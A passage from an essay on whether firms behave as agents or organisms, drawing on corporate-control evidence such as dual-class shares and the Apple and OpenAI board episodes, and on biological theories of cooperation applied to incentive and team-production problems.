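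Morgan also objected that the metaphor can turn into an ideology, as people move from saying that organisations are like organisms to saying that they ought to be. His example was personnel management, which he thought tends to treat employees as objects to develop rather than as people who can choose their own future. If unity is seen as health, a union official who opposes the plant closure looks like an infection, when she may be representing people who will lose by it. Case and colleagues compare Morgan's metaphors to totems, the emblems by which a group identifies itself, and argue that each totem brings a taboo. Under the organism totem, it is taboo to hold out for a separate view.

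Suppose a company closes a plant, and its executives receive bonuses for the closure while its shareholders receive a larger dividend. Saying that the company "had to shed" the plant to stay healthy describes a transfer from some people to others as something that happened inside one individual. This description also leaves nobody to answer for the decision, since a body doesn't owe its cells an explanation. On the view that a firm is an instrument, we should ask who controlled it, as we would ask who was holding a hammer that broke a window.

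The objection makes two claims. The first is that the aims of a few people explain what a firm does, and the second is that talk of the firm's own aims protects those people. The second could be true even if the first is false. If nobody controlled the washing-machine maker, its executives could still use the comparison with a body to avoid awkward questions. The comparison could also be convenient for executives without being wrong. Morgan wanted managers to use several pictures together, and the instrument picture can also mislead, by making the people at the top seem more powerful than they are. To find out how powerful they are, we need to look at who has the votes and what they can do with them.

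### Managers who own almost nothing

Adam Smith doubted in 1776 that directors who manage other people's money would watch over it as partners watch over their own. For *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means listed the largest shareholders of the biggest American companies and found that top managers often held trivial amounts of stock. They classified 44% of the 200 largest companies outside finance as controlled by their managers. Ma and Shleifer (2025) write in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* that the people who run major companies often own at most one or two percent of the stock, unless they are founders or founders' heirs.

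A manager with 1% of the votes can control a company if the other 99% belong to people who will not act together. Someone who owns a few hundred shares gains almost nothing by studying the accounts, and finding 50,000 others who agree with her would cost far more than her shares are worth. The managers send out voting forms that list their own candidates for the board, and most shareholders either sign the form or throw it away. The directors the managers proposed then appoint the next managers.

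Berle and Means worried mostly about managers taking the company's money for themselves. They wrote that when managers own only a tiny fraction, "profits at the expense of the corporation become practically clear gain" to them. Ma and Shleifer explain why this is harder to prevent than waste. A larger stake discourages waste, as in Jensen and Meckling's perks example. Even a modest stake may be enough if the manager gets only a few cents' worth of enjoyment from each euro wasted. But if a manager who owns 5% of a firm sells it his own land for €1 million too much, he gains €1 million and loses only €50,000. No realistic stake would discourage him, which is why Berle and Means looked to the law for protection.

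Managers without shares can still lose control of a firm, however. If they run it badly enough, its shares become cheap, and someone can buy a majority and replace them. Ma and Shleifer cite a count that 143 of the 500 largest American companies in *Fortune* magazine's list lost their independence in the 1980s. Founders have found a way to avoid being replaced like this.

### Founders with most of the votes

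A firm with dual-class shares has two kinds of share, one with more votes than the other. The founder typically keeps the high-vote shares and sells low-vote ones to the public. Both kinds usually pay the same dividend, so the founder can sell most of her claim on the profits and still hold a majority of the votes.

Suppose that each high-vote share carries *k* votes and each ordinary share carries one, and that the founder holds all the high-vote shares, which make up a fraction *s* of the total. She outvotes everyone else if

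*ks* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(*k* + 1).

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, the most common arrangement, needs just over 1/11 of the equity, or about 9.1%, to hold a majority of the votes. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) illustrates this with a company that has 1,000 shares. The founder's 91 high-vote shares carry 910 votes, one more than the public's 909 ordinary shares. With twenty votes a share, as at Lyft and Pinterest, the threshold falls to 4.8%. The founder of the games company Zynga had seventy votes a share, which would lower the threshold to 1.4% if he held all the shares with extra votes.

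Some firms' charters guarantee a level of control instead of setting a ratio of votes per share. The Ford family's stake in Ford fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015, but the charter kept its share of the votes at 40%. The family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of the directors with less than 11% of the equity. When Snap, the owner of Snapchat, first sold shares to the public in 2017, the new shares had no votes.

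SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded, is the largest recent case. It went public in June 2026 in the biggest share sale on record. In mid-October it had 8.25 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion Class B shares with ten votes each, according to *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for the period to the end of September. The Class B shares are 39.3% of the total but carry 86.6% of the votes. Musk owns most of the Class B shares. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX's prospectus for the sale, put his share of the votes at about 82.4%. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) put his share of the equity at about 42%.

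The prospectus also gives Class B holders the right to elect a majority of the board by themselves. At the October figures, someone with just over half the Class B shares could choose most of the directors while owning 19.6% of the company. Before the sale, officials from several public pension funds objected that this breaks the principle of one share, one vote. In Fortune's (2026) summary of their complaint, the other shareholders carry most of the economic risk while Musk has control.

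Bebchuk and Kastiel think a founder with a small stake has less reason to serve the other shareholders than either a hired manager or a majority owner. A hired manager can lose her job in a takeover, and a majority owner, though safe from takeover, bears most of the loss from her own mistakes. A founder who controls the votes with 10% of the equity has neither reason to be careful. Suppose staying on as chief executive is worth €10 million to her, and a better replacement would raise the firm's value. If she owned half the shares, she would step down if the firm's value would rise by more than €20 million. With 10%, the rise would have to exceed €100 million, and with 5%, €200 million. More than 80% of the dual-class companies they examined would allow the person in control to keep control with less than 10% of the equity.

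Such votes can also mislead outsiders about what a company's owners want. Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares, according to a shareholder proposal reproduced in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. If he voted against a proposal and every other shareholder voted for it, it would fail by 61% to 39%, and a newspaper could truthfully report that Meta's shareholders had rejected it. The proposal asks Meta to publish the results for each share class separately, which would show whose votes decided the outcome.

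Adams and Ferreira found that about 35% of the American firms that went public in 2025 gave some shares more votes than others, up from about 10% in 2000. Most of the increase came from venture-backed companies, and founder-led technology firms dominate the recent cases. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the AI company's filing for a public listing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale.

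Adams and Ferreira are less worried than Bebchuk and Kastiel. They found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at dual-class firms than at others. They also describe theoretical work in which separating votes from profits makes it easier to replace a founder. In an ordinary firm, a buyer who wants control must also buy a large claim on future profits. The founder knows more than the buyer about those profits and may hold out for a price so high that the sale falls through. If a small block of high-vote shares is enough for control, the sale includes a smaller claim on profits, so the two sides have less to disagree about.

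The argument works only if the founder is willing to sell. At Tesla, which has a single class of shares, Musk demanded more control because he did not want to build "a robot army here" and then lose his position. Someone with that motive may refuse any price. The finding about chief executives is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a founder with most of the votes can give the job to someone else, and later dismiss that person, without giving up any control.

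### What one person at the top changes

We can tell from votes who could decide, but a founder or chief executive with the power to change a firm might still make little difference to it. In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 top managers who had worked at more than one large American company. They found that managers took some of their habits with them when they moved, which would not happen if firms shaped their managers and not the reverse. An executive whose last company had bought many others, for example, tended to go on buying companies at the next one. The differences between managers were especially important for acquisitions, diversification, dividends and cost-cutting. Managers with business degrees were on average more aggressive, and older generations more cautious.

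Boards choose managers deliberately. A board that has already decided to cut costs may hire someone known for cutting them, and the cuts that follow are then partly the board's doing. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the firm's plans, such as death or illness. They found that company policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but changed unusually sharply when the board had forced the chief executive out. This suggests that a new manager's style matters most when the directors wanted a change and picked someone to make it. The finding fits poorly with the view that the chief executive simply uses the firm as a tool, but it fits the view that the board does.

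In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon avoided the selection problem by studying Danish chief executives who were hospitalised. The same person remained in the post, and the illness usually had nothing to do with the business. Profitability and investment fell while the chief executive was away, and fell further in growing firms and family-controlled ones. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

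These results show that many firms depend heavily on one person, at least among the mostly small and private firms in the Danish data, but they don't show that the firm is that person's instrument. A chief executive does choose goals, but if profits fall while she is ill, we can't tell whether the firm needed her to choose its goals or only to settle arguments and sign contracts. Bertrand and Schoar's evidence bears more directly on goals, because an executive who buys companies wherever she works seems to bring a preference with her.

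### Seats for workers

If a firm serves whoever controls it, giving votes to different people should change what it does. A German reform in August 1994 created something close to an experiment on this. Stock corporations generally had to give workers' representatives a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The reform removed this duty for newly incorporated companies with fewer than 500 employees, while similar existing companies had to keep their worker directors. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies incorporated just before and just after the change.

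Some economists had predicted that worker directors would raise wages and that investors, expecting this, would put less money into buildings and machines. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found no effect on wages and no clear effect on profitability. Firms with worker directors had more capital. They also outsourced less of their production and employed somewhat more skilled workers.

A defender of the instrument view can point out that a third of the seats does not give workers control. The shareholders' directors can outvote the workers' directors two to one whenever they agree, so the lack of a pay rise is what one would expect if shareholders had kept control. Even in German firms with more than 2,000 employees, where workers elect half the supervisory board, the chair normally comes from the shareholders' side and has a casting vote.

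But the same reasoning does not explain why the firms invested more and outsourced less. Directors who could not win a vote against united opposition seem to have changed what their firms did. They may have learned enough about the firm's plans to trust the managers, or told the other directors things the managers had left out. Either way, which side has the majority does not always determine what a board does. The study doesn't show what would happen if workers held a majority. Morgan doubted that even workers' cooperatives escape the usual pattern, because one manager or a small group tends to end up making the important decisions.

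### Jobs at Apple and Altman at OpenAI

Kuipers replies to the instrument view with the case of Steve Jobs, whom Apple removed in 1985. He argues that this would have been impossible if Apple and its founder had been the same agent. He believes few large corporations are controlled by one person. In his account, even a founder stays in charge only while others see the founder's actions as consistent with the corporation's goals. Checks and balances among the corporation's "organs", he says, usually prevent one person from changing its priorities.

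Jobs had recruited John Sculley from PepsiCo to be chief executive, and the two fell out as Macintosh sales disappointed. The directors backed Sculley in May 1985, and Jobs lost his post as head of the Macintosh division. He stayed on as chairman without real duties and resigned in September.

The case proves that Apple was not Jobs, but not that Apple was an agent, because the members of a chess club can also expel its founder by outvoting him. Perhaps control of Apple had only passed from Jobs to Sculley and the directors. Kuipers concedes that the episode can be seen as a political process among senior managers, but he thinks the same process was also how the corporation reached its decision. He compares it to competing signals in a brain, where some neurons excite and others inhibit until one signal wins. Brains do work somewhat like this, but the people involved each had a career to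 protect, unlike neurons, and that helps explain who sided with whom.

Jobs's removal also depended on how Apple had divided its votes. He owned about 11% of the shares, which carried one vote each. If his shares had carried ten votes each and everyone else's one, he would have had about 55% of the votes and could have replaced the directors before they replaced him. Apple would have had the same engineers, factories and sales figures, so by Kuipers's test, whether it was a separate agent from its founder would have depended on one clause in its charter. When Jobs returned in 1997, he cancelled many of Apple's products and changed its direction, which checks and balances were supposed to prevent.

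In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the dismissal last. The company was then a charity whose board controlled a profit-making subsidiary. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Altman had no high-vote shares with which to stop them. But Microsoft, which had promised about $13 billion and had no seat on the board, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him remained on the board.

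Peter French would count both the dismissal and the return as OpenAI's decisions, because the board had authority over each. His test therefore seems fairly easy to pass. Most of the directors who made the first decision left rather than changing their minds, which weakens the argument that a single agent sensibly reconsidered after discovering that its decision would leave it with almost no staff. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that sale in doubt. A coalition of staff and investors won because it could threaten to take away the people the company needed.

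It is more plausible to say that Apple acted as a whole. The directors used a power they already had to settle a dispute over how the company should be run, and the company followed their decision. A coalition won there too, but through the firm's own procedure. At OpenAI, the outcome depended on what people outside the boardroom could threaten to do, and someone who had studied only the firm's rules would have predicted the wrong winner. The OpenAI case also counts against a simple form of the instrument view, because the directors were the obvious people to identify as in control, yet they controlled very little once the staff refused to work for them.

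### One controller and thousands of employees

A founder with a majority of the votes is close to being the kind of dictator whose group List and Pettit do not count as an agent in its own right. Whether her firm counts as one depends on how many of its attitudes are really hers.

Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, so he can overrule any judgement made there if he notices it and cares enough. But the company acts on thousands of beliefs he has never heard of, which people form as they test parts, compare suppliers and forecast costs. On the many questions he never looks at, the company's procedures and other people's judgement determine what it does, much as they would if no one held a majority.

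Elon Musk's aims are a better guide to SpaceX's larger decisions than its record is, though the record is more useful for predicting how it will prepare its next launch. In February 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, an AI company that had itself acquired the social network X a year earlier. SpaceX describes all three as having been under common control. Knowing who controlled them would have been more help in predicting that a rocket company would buy a social network than knowing SpaceX's launch record.

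Concentrated control therefore leaves some of what makes a firm look like an agent. Whoever controls the firm chooses its largest goals, but people across the organisation still learn about the world and act on it. Such a firm has little independence from its founder, and when she takes an interest in a decision, saying that she made it is more informative than saying that the firm did. Naming her explains little, however, about decisions that nobody at the top has thought about.

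The controller may be a group. Members of the Ford family have to decide how to use their 40% of the votes, and if three cousins vote on linked questions, their decisions as a group can contradict each other as easily as those of three judges can.

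## Whether a firm's members share interests as an organism's cells do

Nothing like the struggles at Apple and OpenAI happens among the cells of a healthy body. But the remote ancestors of all animal cells lived alone and competed with one another, and biologists now have a fairly good account of how their descendants came to cooperate. We can therefore ask whether anything in a firm leads its members to cooperate in a similar way.

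Biologists use "interest" in a narrow sense, in which a cell or a bee has an interest in whatever would leave more copies of its genes, even though a cell has no wants. An employee's interests are her pay, health, family and whatever else she cares about. The two can still be compared, because in both cases we can ask how often what is good for the part is also good for the whole.

### How cells came to share an interest

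A human body grows from one fertilised egg, so all its cells have the same genes, apart from mutations that occur as they divide (Howe, Rink and colleagues, *Multicellularity in animals*, 2022). A skin cell that dies without descendants loses nothing in evolutionary terms if its death helps the body's eggs or sperm, which carry the same genes.

Biologists measure this overlap by relatedness, *r*, the probability that two individuals share a gene because they inherited it from the same source. It is 1 between the cells of one body and 0.5 between human brothers and sisters. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

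*rb* > *c*,

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has and *c* the number the helper gives up. Suppose that helping costs two offspring and gives a relative three more. The gene spreads among the cells of a body, because 1 × 3 is more than 2, but not among siblings, because 0.5 × 3 is only 1.5.

Starting from a single cell also exposes mutants to selection between bodies. A mutation might make some of a body's cells divide faster and do less for the body, and those cells would become more common within it. But if one of them becomes the egg for the next body, all of that body's cells will be mutants. With no normal cells to make up for what the mutants fail to do, that body competes poorly with others.

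Many animals, including all vertebrates, also set their reproductive cells apart early. The nematode worm *C. elegans* does so after four rounds of cell division, and a human embryo after several weeks. From then on, a mutation in a lung cell cannot reach the next generation, so lung cells can spread their genes only by helping the eggs or sperm.

Bodies also police their cells. Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, point out that cells in a body cannot move away from cheats, which are cells that benefit from cooperation without contributing. A body therefore needs an immune system and other ways to find and remove cheats.

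Not every animal has all these safeguards. Hydras reproduce by budding off lumps of many cells, and flatworm strains that reproduce only by splitting have lived in laboratories for decades with no obvious harm. Howe and colleagues think the potential for conflict inside animals is more common than biologists have assumed, although open conflict seems rare. A body can apparently hold together without every safeguard, but even the flatworm's cells are very nearly clones, unlike the members of a firm.

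### The conflicts that remain

Cancer is the clearest case of conflict inside a body. Maley and colleagues list six things that cells must do for a complex body to work: limit their own division, die when the body needs them to, share resources, stick to specialised jobs, maintain the material around them, and stay in place. In cancers, cells stop doing these things and multiply at the body's expense. In a spreading tumour, for example, some cells no longer stay in place.

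Successful cancer cells also gain only in the short term, as Howe and colleagues note, because they nearly always die with the patient. The exceptions are a few contagious cancers, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, whose cells pass from one animal to another. A dishonest employee is more like one of these cells than a cell in an ordinary tumour. He can collect his bonus and join another firm before anyone discovers the damage, so he may not suffer if his old firm fails.

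Some stretches of DNA also increase their own transmission at the expense of the organism's other genes, even when this harms the organism or does nothing for it (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). Normally, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has a 50% chance of reaching a given offspring. But according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026), 90% to 100% of a male carrier's offspring in house mice inherit a set of linked genes called the *t*-haplotype, because it disables the sperm that lack it. It has not replaced the ordinary version because mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant.

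Honeybees are a better guide to firms than mice are, because a colony consists of separate animals. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) tested about 1,950 male eggs from four colonies for variants of an enzyme that the queen could not have passed on, and estimated that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs. Yet only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son, because other workers remove worker-laid eggs. At the rate Visscher measured, half are gone in under half an hour.

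The arithmetic of relatedness offers a reason for this. As Ratnieks and Visscher explained in 1989, a worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5 and to a brother 0.25. Her relatedness to a sister's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. If there were *k* of them, with equal shares of the offspring, the average is

0.125 + 0.25/*k*.

If a honeybee queen mated with only one male, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons would be 0.375, higher than her relatedness to her brothers. But queens mate with 10 to 20 males, and with 15 the figure falls to about 0.14, which is lower than her relatedness to her brothers. A worker therefore passes on the most genes if she lays eggs herself and stops her sisters from doing so. When nearly all the workers stop one another from reproducing, the queen is the mother of almost every male. Relatedness may not fully explain this behavior. *Conflict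 over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists have paid too little attention to another possible reason, that workers who reproduce make the colony less productive.

Honeybees show that policing, as well as close kinship, can produce cooperation. Workers remove eggs laid by other workers, and one explanation for why they do this so strictly is that workers with many different fathers are less closely related than the offspring of a single pair. Someone who thinks firms resemble organisms could say that auditors and supervisors play a similar policing role in a firm.

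Bees have an important conflict over reproduction that cells lack. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, observes that a body cell has no stake in which cell becomes an egg, because they all carry the same genes. A worker in an early insect colony did have a stake in who replaced the queen, because she was more closely related to her own offspring than to her sister's. A firm resembles the early colony in this respect, because its managers, as Morgan observed, compete for the posts above them.

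### What makes a group an organism

Drawing on these findings, the American biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed in *Beyond society* (2009) that an organism is a unit whose parts cooperate almost unanimously and have very little conflict. Organismality is the degree to which a unit meets this standard. On their account, an organism's parts need not touch, belong to the same species, be close relatives or descend from a single cell. This helps the organism view, because a firm's members belong to the same species but would not meet the other three conditions.

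High cooperation and low conflict are separate scales. The slides for a talk by Queller and Strassmann, *What is an organism?*, arrange living groups on a chart with four corners:

| | Much conflict | Little conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Societies, such as a human city | Organisms, such as a mouse or a honeybee colony |
| **Little cooperation** | Competitors, such as a lion and a gazelle | Simple groups, such as a clone of aphids |

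The chart places groups by how their members actually behave. Aphids in a clone have identical genes and no reason to fight, but most do little for one another. City residents do a great deal for one another but also rob, sue and undercut one another. Kinship and dependence may explain a group's position on the chart, but they do not define it, so having unrelated members does not by itself disqualify a firm from being an organism.

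The definition also excludes some groups that look harmonious. Certain ants capture the young of another species, which grow up to work in the captors' nest. *Problems of multi-species organisms* (Queller and Strassmann 2016) does not count such a nest as an organism, even if it runs smoothly, because the captives did not evolve to help their captors. The paper requires each part to have evolved to help the others. Employees did not evolve to help firms, so a strict reading of this requirement excludes every firm. A looser reading would ask whether people do the work because it benefits them too or only because they have no alternative. By that standard, a firm staffed by forced labourers would not qualify as an organism however well it ran, which seems right.

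Strassmann and Queller (2010) added a further condition that an organism's parts must not also belong to a larger whole that is equally unified. A liver cell therefore does not count as a separate organism, even though its parts cooperate very well. A subsidiary that takes all its orders from a parent company fails for the same reason. An independent firm might pass, since any trade association it belongs to is usually much less unified.

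Whether a firm's members share interests as cells do also depends on how unified we think whole societies are. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, suggests that human society is turning into a higher-level individual. Carmel's evidence is that societies have grown from bands of a few dozen people to states of more than a billion, that occupations have multiplied from two or three to thousands, and that hardly anyone can now survive outside society. The last point counts against seeing the firm as an organism, because an accountant who leaves the washing-machine maker can find another job within a month, but she would find it very hard to live without farmers, doctors and electricity. If people are becoming parts of anything, it is more likely to be a whole economy than a particular employer. Carmel also reports the common objection that people divide their loyalties among many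 groups, which applies to firms at least as much as to nations.

### Unions of like and unlike parts

Biologists distinguish two ways that independent organisms have joined into one. In a fraternal union, the parts are of the same kind and closely related, like the cells of an animal or the bees in a hive. Some can give up reproduction because their relatives pass on the same genes. In an egalitarian union, the parts are of different kinds. The best-known example is the mitochondrion, which supplies energy to the cells of animals and plants and descends from a bacterium that began living inside another cell. Unrelated partners don't pass on each other's genes, so each has to keep reproducing.

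An egalitarian union is the better model for a firm. Engineers and accountants are useful to each other because they can do different things, and each expects to benefit. Kinship plays no part, except in some family businesses.

Queller and Strassmann describe what holds such unions together. It helps if the partners pass into the next generation together. A mitochondrion in an egg cell can have descendants only if the egg does, so it would harm itself by harming the egg. It also helps if the partnership lasts, because a partner that helps now will still be there to benefit later. Unions are also more stable when each side controls something the other needs. Bean plants, for example, control the carbon and the bacteria in their roots control the nitrogen, and neither can easily take the other's supply.

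Conflict returns when parts of an organism don't share the same route to the next generation. Mitochondria usually pass only from mothers to offspring, so those in males are rarely passed on. In many plants whose flowers have both male and female parts, mutant mitochondria make the male parts sterile, and genes in the nucleus have evolved that restore their fertility.

Queller and Strassmann do not think that an animal and its gut microbes form one organism, even though many of the microbes are useful. The mixture of species changes with diet, most microbes do not pass directly from parent to offspring, and in many animals they spend much of their time outside the host. Microbes that "have to take care of business elsewhere" are unlikely to be fully committed to the host. The same could be said of most employees, who also have interests outside the firm.

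### One model for cells and colleagues

A simple model shows how much difference shared interests make. Suppose that *n* members of a group each choose an effort *e*, at a personal cost of *e*²/2. Each unit of effort adds one unit to the group's output, which the members divide equally. Member *i* then receives

(*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> + … + *e*<sub>n</sub>)/*n* − *e*<sub>i</sub>²/2.

The group as a whole does best when everyone chooses an effort of 1, because up to that point another unit of effort adds more to output than it costs. But a member who cares only about herself receives just 1/*n* of what she adds. If she also gives a weight of *r* to each of the other members' payoffs, she counts a further *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is the part of her extra output that goes to them. She therefore chooses

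*e* = 1/*n* + *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Members | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.50005 | 1 |

If *r* is relatedness, the right-hand column describes the cells of a body and the middle one a group of full siblings. Effort in both hardly depends on group size, but among unrelated members it collapses as the group grows. A group of 100 unrelated members gets only about 2% of its potential net benefit, while 100 siblings would get about 75%.

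The weight *r* can also come from a shared fate. A mitochondrion is unrelated to its host's other genes, but if it can multiply only when the host does, the host's success counts for it almost as much as its own. *r* is then close to 1 in daughters. It is 0 in sons, which do not pass mitochondria on, and the mutant mitochondria in plants fail to support these male offspring.

Employees of a large firm start near the left-hand column because they are not related and most could find another job if the firm failed. Profit-sharing alone will not move them far from it, because in a firm of 10,000 an equal share of all profits gives each employee one cent of every extra €100 she produces.

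### Holmström's theorem

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no way of dividing the output will solve this problem if people can observe only the total output and the members' shares always add up to exactly that total. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls the second condition budget balance.

When pay changes smoothly with output, a member will choose the best effort only if her pay rises by one unit for each unit she adds to output. For this to hold for all 100 members, one extra unit of output would have to raise their total pay by 100 units, but they have only one extra unit to divide. Holmström's proof also covers rules under which pay jumps at some level of output.

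Holmström's solution is to let someone outside the team keep the output when it is too low. In the model, 100 people working at the best level produce 100 units. Suppose an owner pays each of them 1 unit if output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise. A member who expects everyone else to work at that level will do so too, because full effort costs her half a unit and earns her 1, while slacking at all earns her nothing. Alchian and Demsetz thought that a team needs an owner to watch it, but in Holmström's solution the owner is useful because she can take away what the team has produced, and she need not watch anyone.

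Under this contract, a member who expects even one colleague to slack has no reason to work. The owner may also prefer failure. If she secretly pays one worker 1 unit to stay idle, output falls to 99, nobody else is paid, and she keeps 98. Rasmusen (1987) found in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that when members dislike risk, a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one person when output is low, can sometimes work without an outside owner, though few people would probably sign one.

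Smaller teams have an advantage even with ordinary contracts. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) showed in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that when an employer sees only joint output, smaller teams can write more efficient contracts than larger ones. They also found American employment data consistent with this. Large firms can use this advantage by dividing into small teams, but the teams may then compete for budgets.

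### Pay that follows the individual

Holmström's problem disappears if an employer can measure what each person does. Safelite, an American company that replaces broken car windscreens, could do this. In 1994 and 1995 it switched its fitters from hourly wages to piece rates, a payment for each windscreen. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose.

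Teaching slides from MIT Sloan, *Safelight Autoglass*, attribute about half of the gain to the same people working more productively and half to the company attracting better workers. An earlier version of Lazear's study found that workers received about half of the first kind of gain in higher wages. Since both sides gained, the old system had left both worse off than they could have been. Under it, the fitters had little reason to fit one more windscreen before going home, though they were not sabotaging the firm.

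The second half of the gain has no good parallel in a body, because a body cannot attract better cells from other bodies by offering them better terms. Firms and their members can choose each other, so a firm may reduce conflict by changing who its members are as well as what they do.

However, the number of windscreens a worker fits is unusually easy to count, and one fitter rarely depends on another. Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010), in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*, report that piece rates have been declining in manufacturing for decades. On an assembly line, a worker who hurries may only pile up parts in front of the next person. Rewards for countable output may also draw effort away from work that an employer cannot count.

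The American bank Wells Fargo is an extreme example. It set branch staff high targets for how many accounts and cards they sold each customer, and bonuses and jobs depended on meeting them. Thousands of employees met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, sometimes with forged signatures. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million over such accounts, which the bank then thought might number two million. The bank said it had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years. A later review raised the possible number of accounts to 3.5 million. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay another $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

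The false accounts earned Wells Fargo very little, since many of them were empty, but they helped employees keep their jobs and helped managers report good sales figures to their superiors. Comparing these employees to cancer cells is misleading because they were responding to the bank's targets, whereas a tumour begins when a cell stops responding to the body's signals. The targets were supposed to bring the employees' interests closer to the bank's but drove them further apart.

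### Supervision, dismissal and promotion

Most employers combine pay with supervision and the threat of dismissal. Suppose an employee would value slacking at €200 a month and her supervisor has a 5% chance each month of catching and dismissing her. The threat deters her if losing the job would cost her more than €4,000, because 5% of €4,000 is €200. The threat works best when she earns more than she could elsewhere, or when she would need a long time to find another job. In a boom, when she could quickly find another job, the firm has to watch her more closely or pay her more.

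A cell faces a harsher penalty than an employee does and has nowhere else to go. Bee colonies also have an advantage over firms in policing. Any of thousands of workers can remove an egg laid by another worker, and on the relatedness account each has a reason to do so. An employee who reports a colleague's false expenses saves the firm money but may get none of it, and she risks making an enemy. Several former Wells Fargo employees said the bank fired them after they reported the false accounts.

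Promotion gives people a reason to work even when nobody can measure how much each of them produced, because a manager often needs to know only who did best. In an earlier version of *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) showed that, in his model, such comparisons are useful only for the information they provide. If bad weather reduces every salesman's figures, for example, comparing them removes its effect. In a real firm, competition can also reward people who keep what they know from their colleagues.

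### The people at the top

Executives are a harder problem because they design the targets and oversee the supervision. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), the economists John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed American companies. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even at a small loss of value, and 78% said they would give up some value to make earnings look smoother.

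These were answers to a questionnaire, so we can't use them to measure how much value the firms lost. The executives may also have been acting for shareholders, since many believed that a missed target would lower the share price and hurt shareholders who wanted to sell soon. But more than three-quarters agreed that managers' concern for their own reputation was part of the explanation. An executive who expects to look for a new job in two years has a reason to prefer good earnings now to a well-maintained factory in ten years.

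Shares that an executive cannot sell for several years would give her a stake in the firm's later results, somewhat as a mitochondrion has a stake in the egg. The match is imperfect because she can still leave and usually owns only a small part of the firm.

### Loyalty and time

Some people work hard for a firm without expecting a reward, because they like their colleagues, believe in the product or would be ashamed to let others down. In the model, such feelings raise *r* directly. If each of 100 members values another member's euro at five cents, effort rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, which is six times as much but still far below the best level of 1. Loyalty can also work against the firm, as when a team hides a friend's mistakes from head office or workers agree among themselves not to work too fast.

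Both loyalty and the threat of dismissal depend on how long people expect to stay. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American employee in January 2024 had been with their employer for 3.9 years, the lowest figure since 2002. The median was 9.6 years for employees aged 55 to 64 and 2.7 years for those aged 25 to 34. These figures cover only time served so far, and many people will stay for years longer. Even so, a typical employee will work for several firms, while a mitochondrion stays in one line of cells.

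Short tenure gives people less reason to invest in a partnership. An engineer who expects to leave next year gains little from training her successor or writing down what she knows. The members of a large American firm resemble the microbes in a gut more than the mitochondria in a cell, because they are numerous, varied and replaceable, and they often leave. Unlike microbes, people can foresee a problem and make an agreement about it. A bonus for completing the handover may be enough to persuade the engineer.

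### Where a firm belongs on the two scales

A successful firm ranks high on cooperation. Thousands of strangers work together on one airliner, and most of them usually do their jobs reasonably well. The firm also ranks fairly high on conflict, at least compared with a mouse or a honeybee colony. The ordinary large firm therefore belongs with Queller and Strassmann's societies, close to the human city, rather than with their organisms.

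This is a judgement about large firms in general, and good measurements could change it. In honeybees, Visscher compared how many eggs the workers laid with how many of their sons grew up, which separates attempts to cheat from successful ones. Researchers could do the same for false expense claims by planting a known number and counting how many the auditors catch. If firms stopped nearly all cheating at little cost, their actual conflict would be low, however much their members' interests differed. If they needed one supervisor for every five workers to do this, the cost of the supervision would itself be a sign of conflict.

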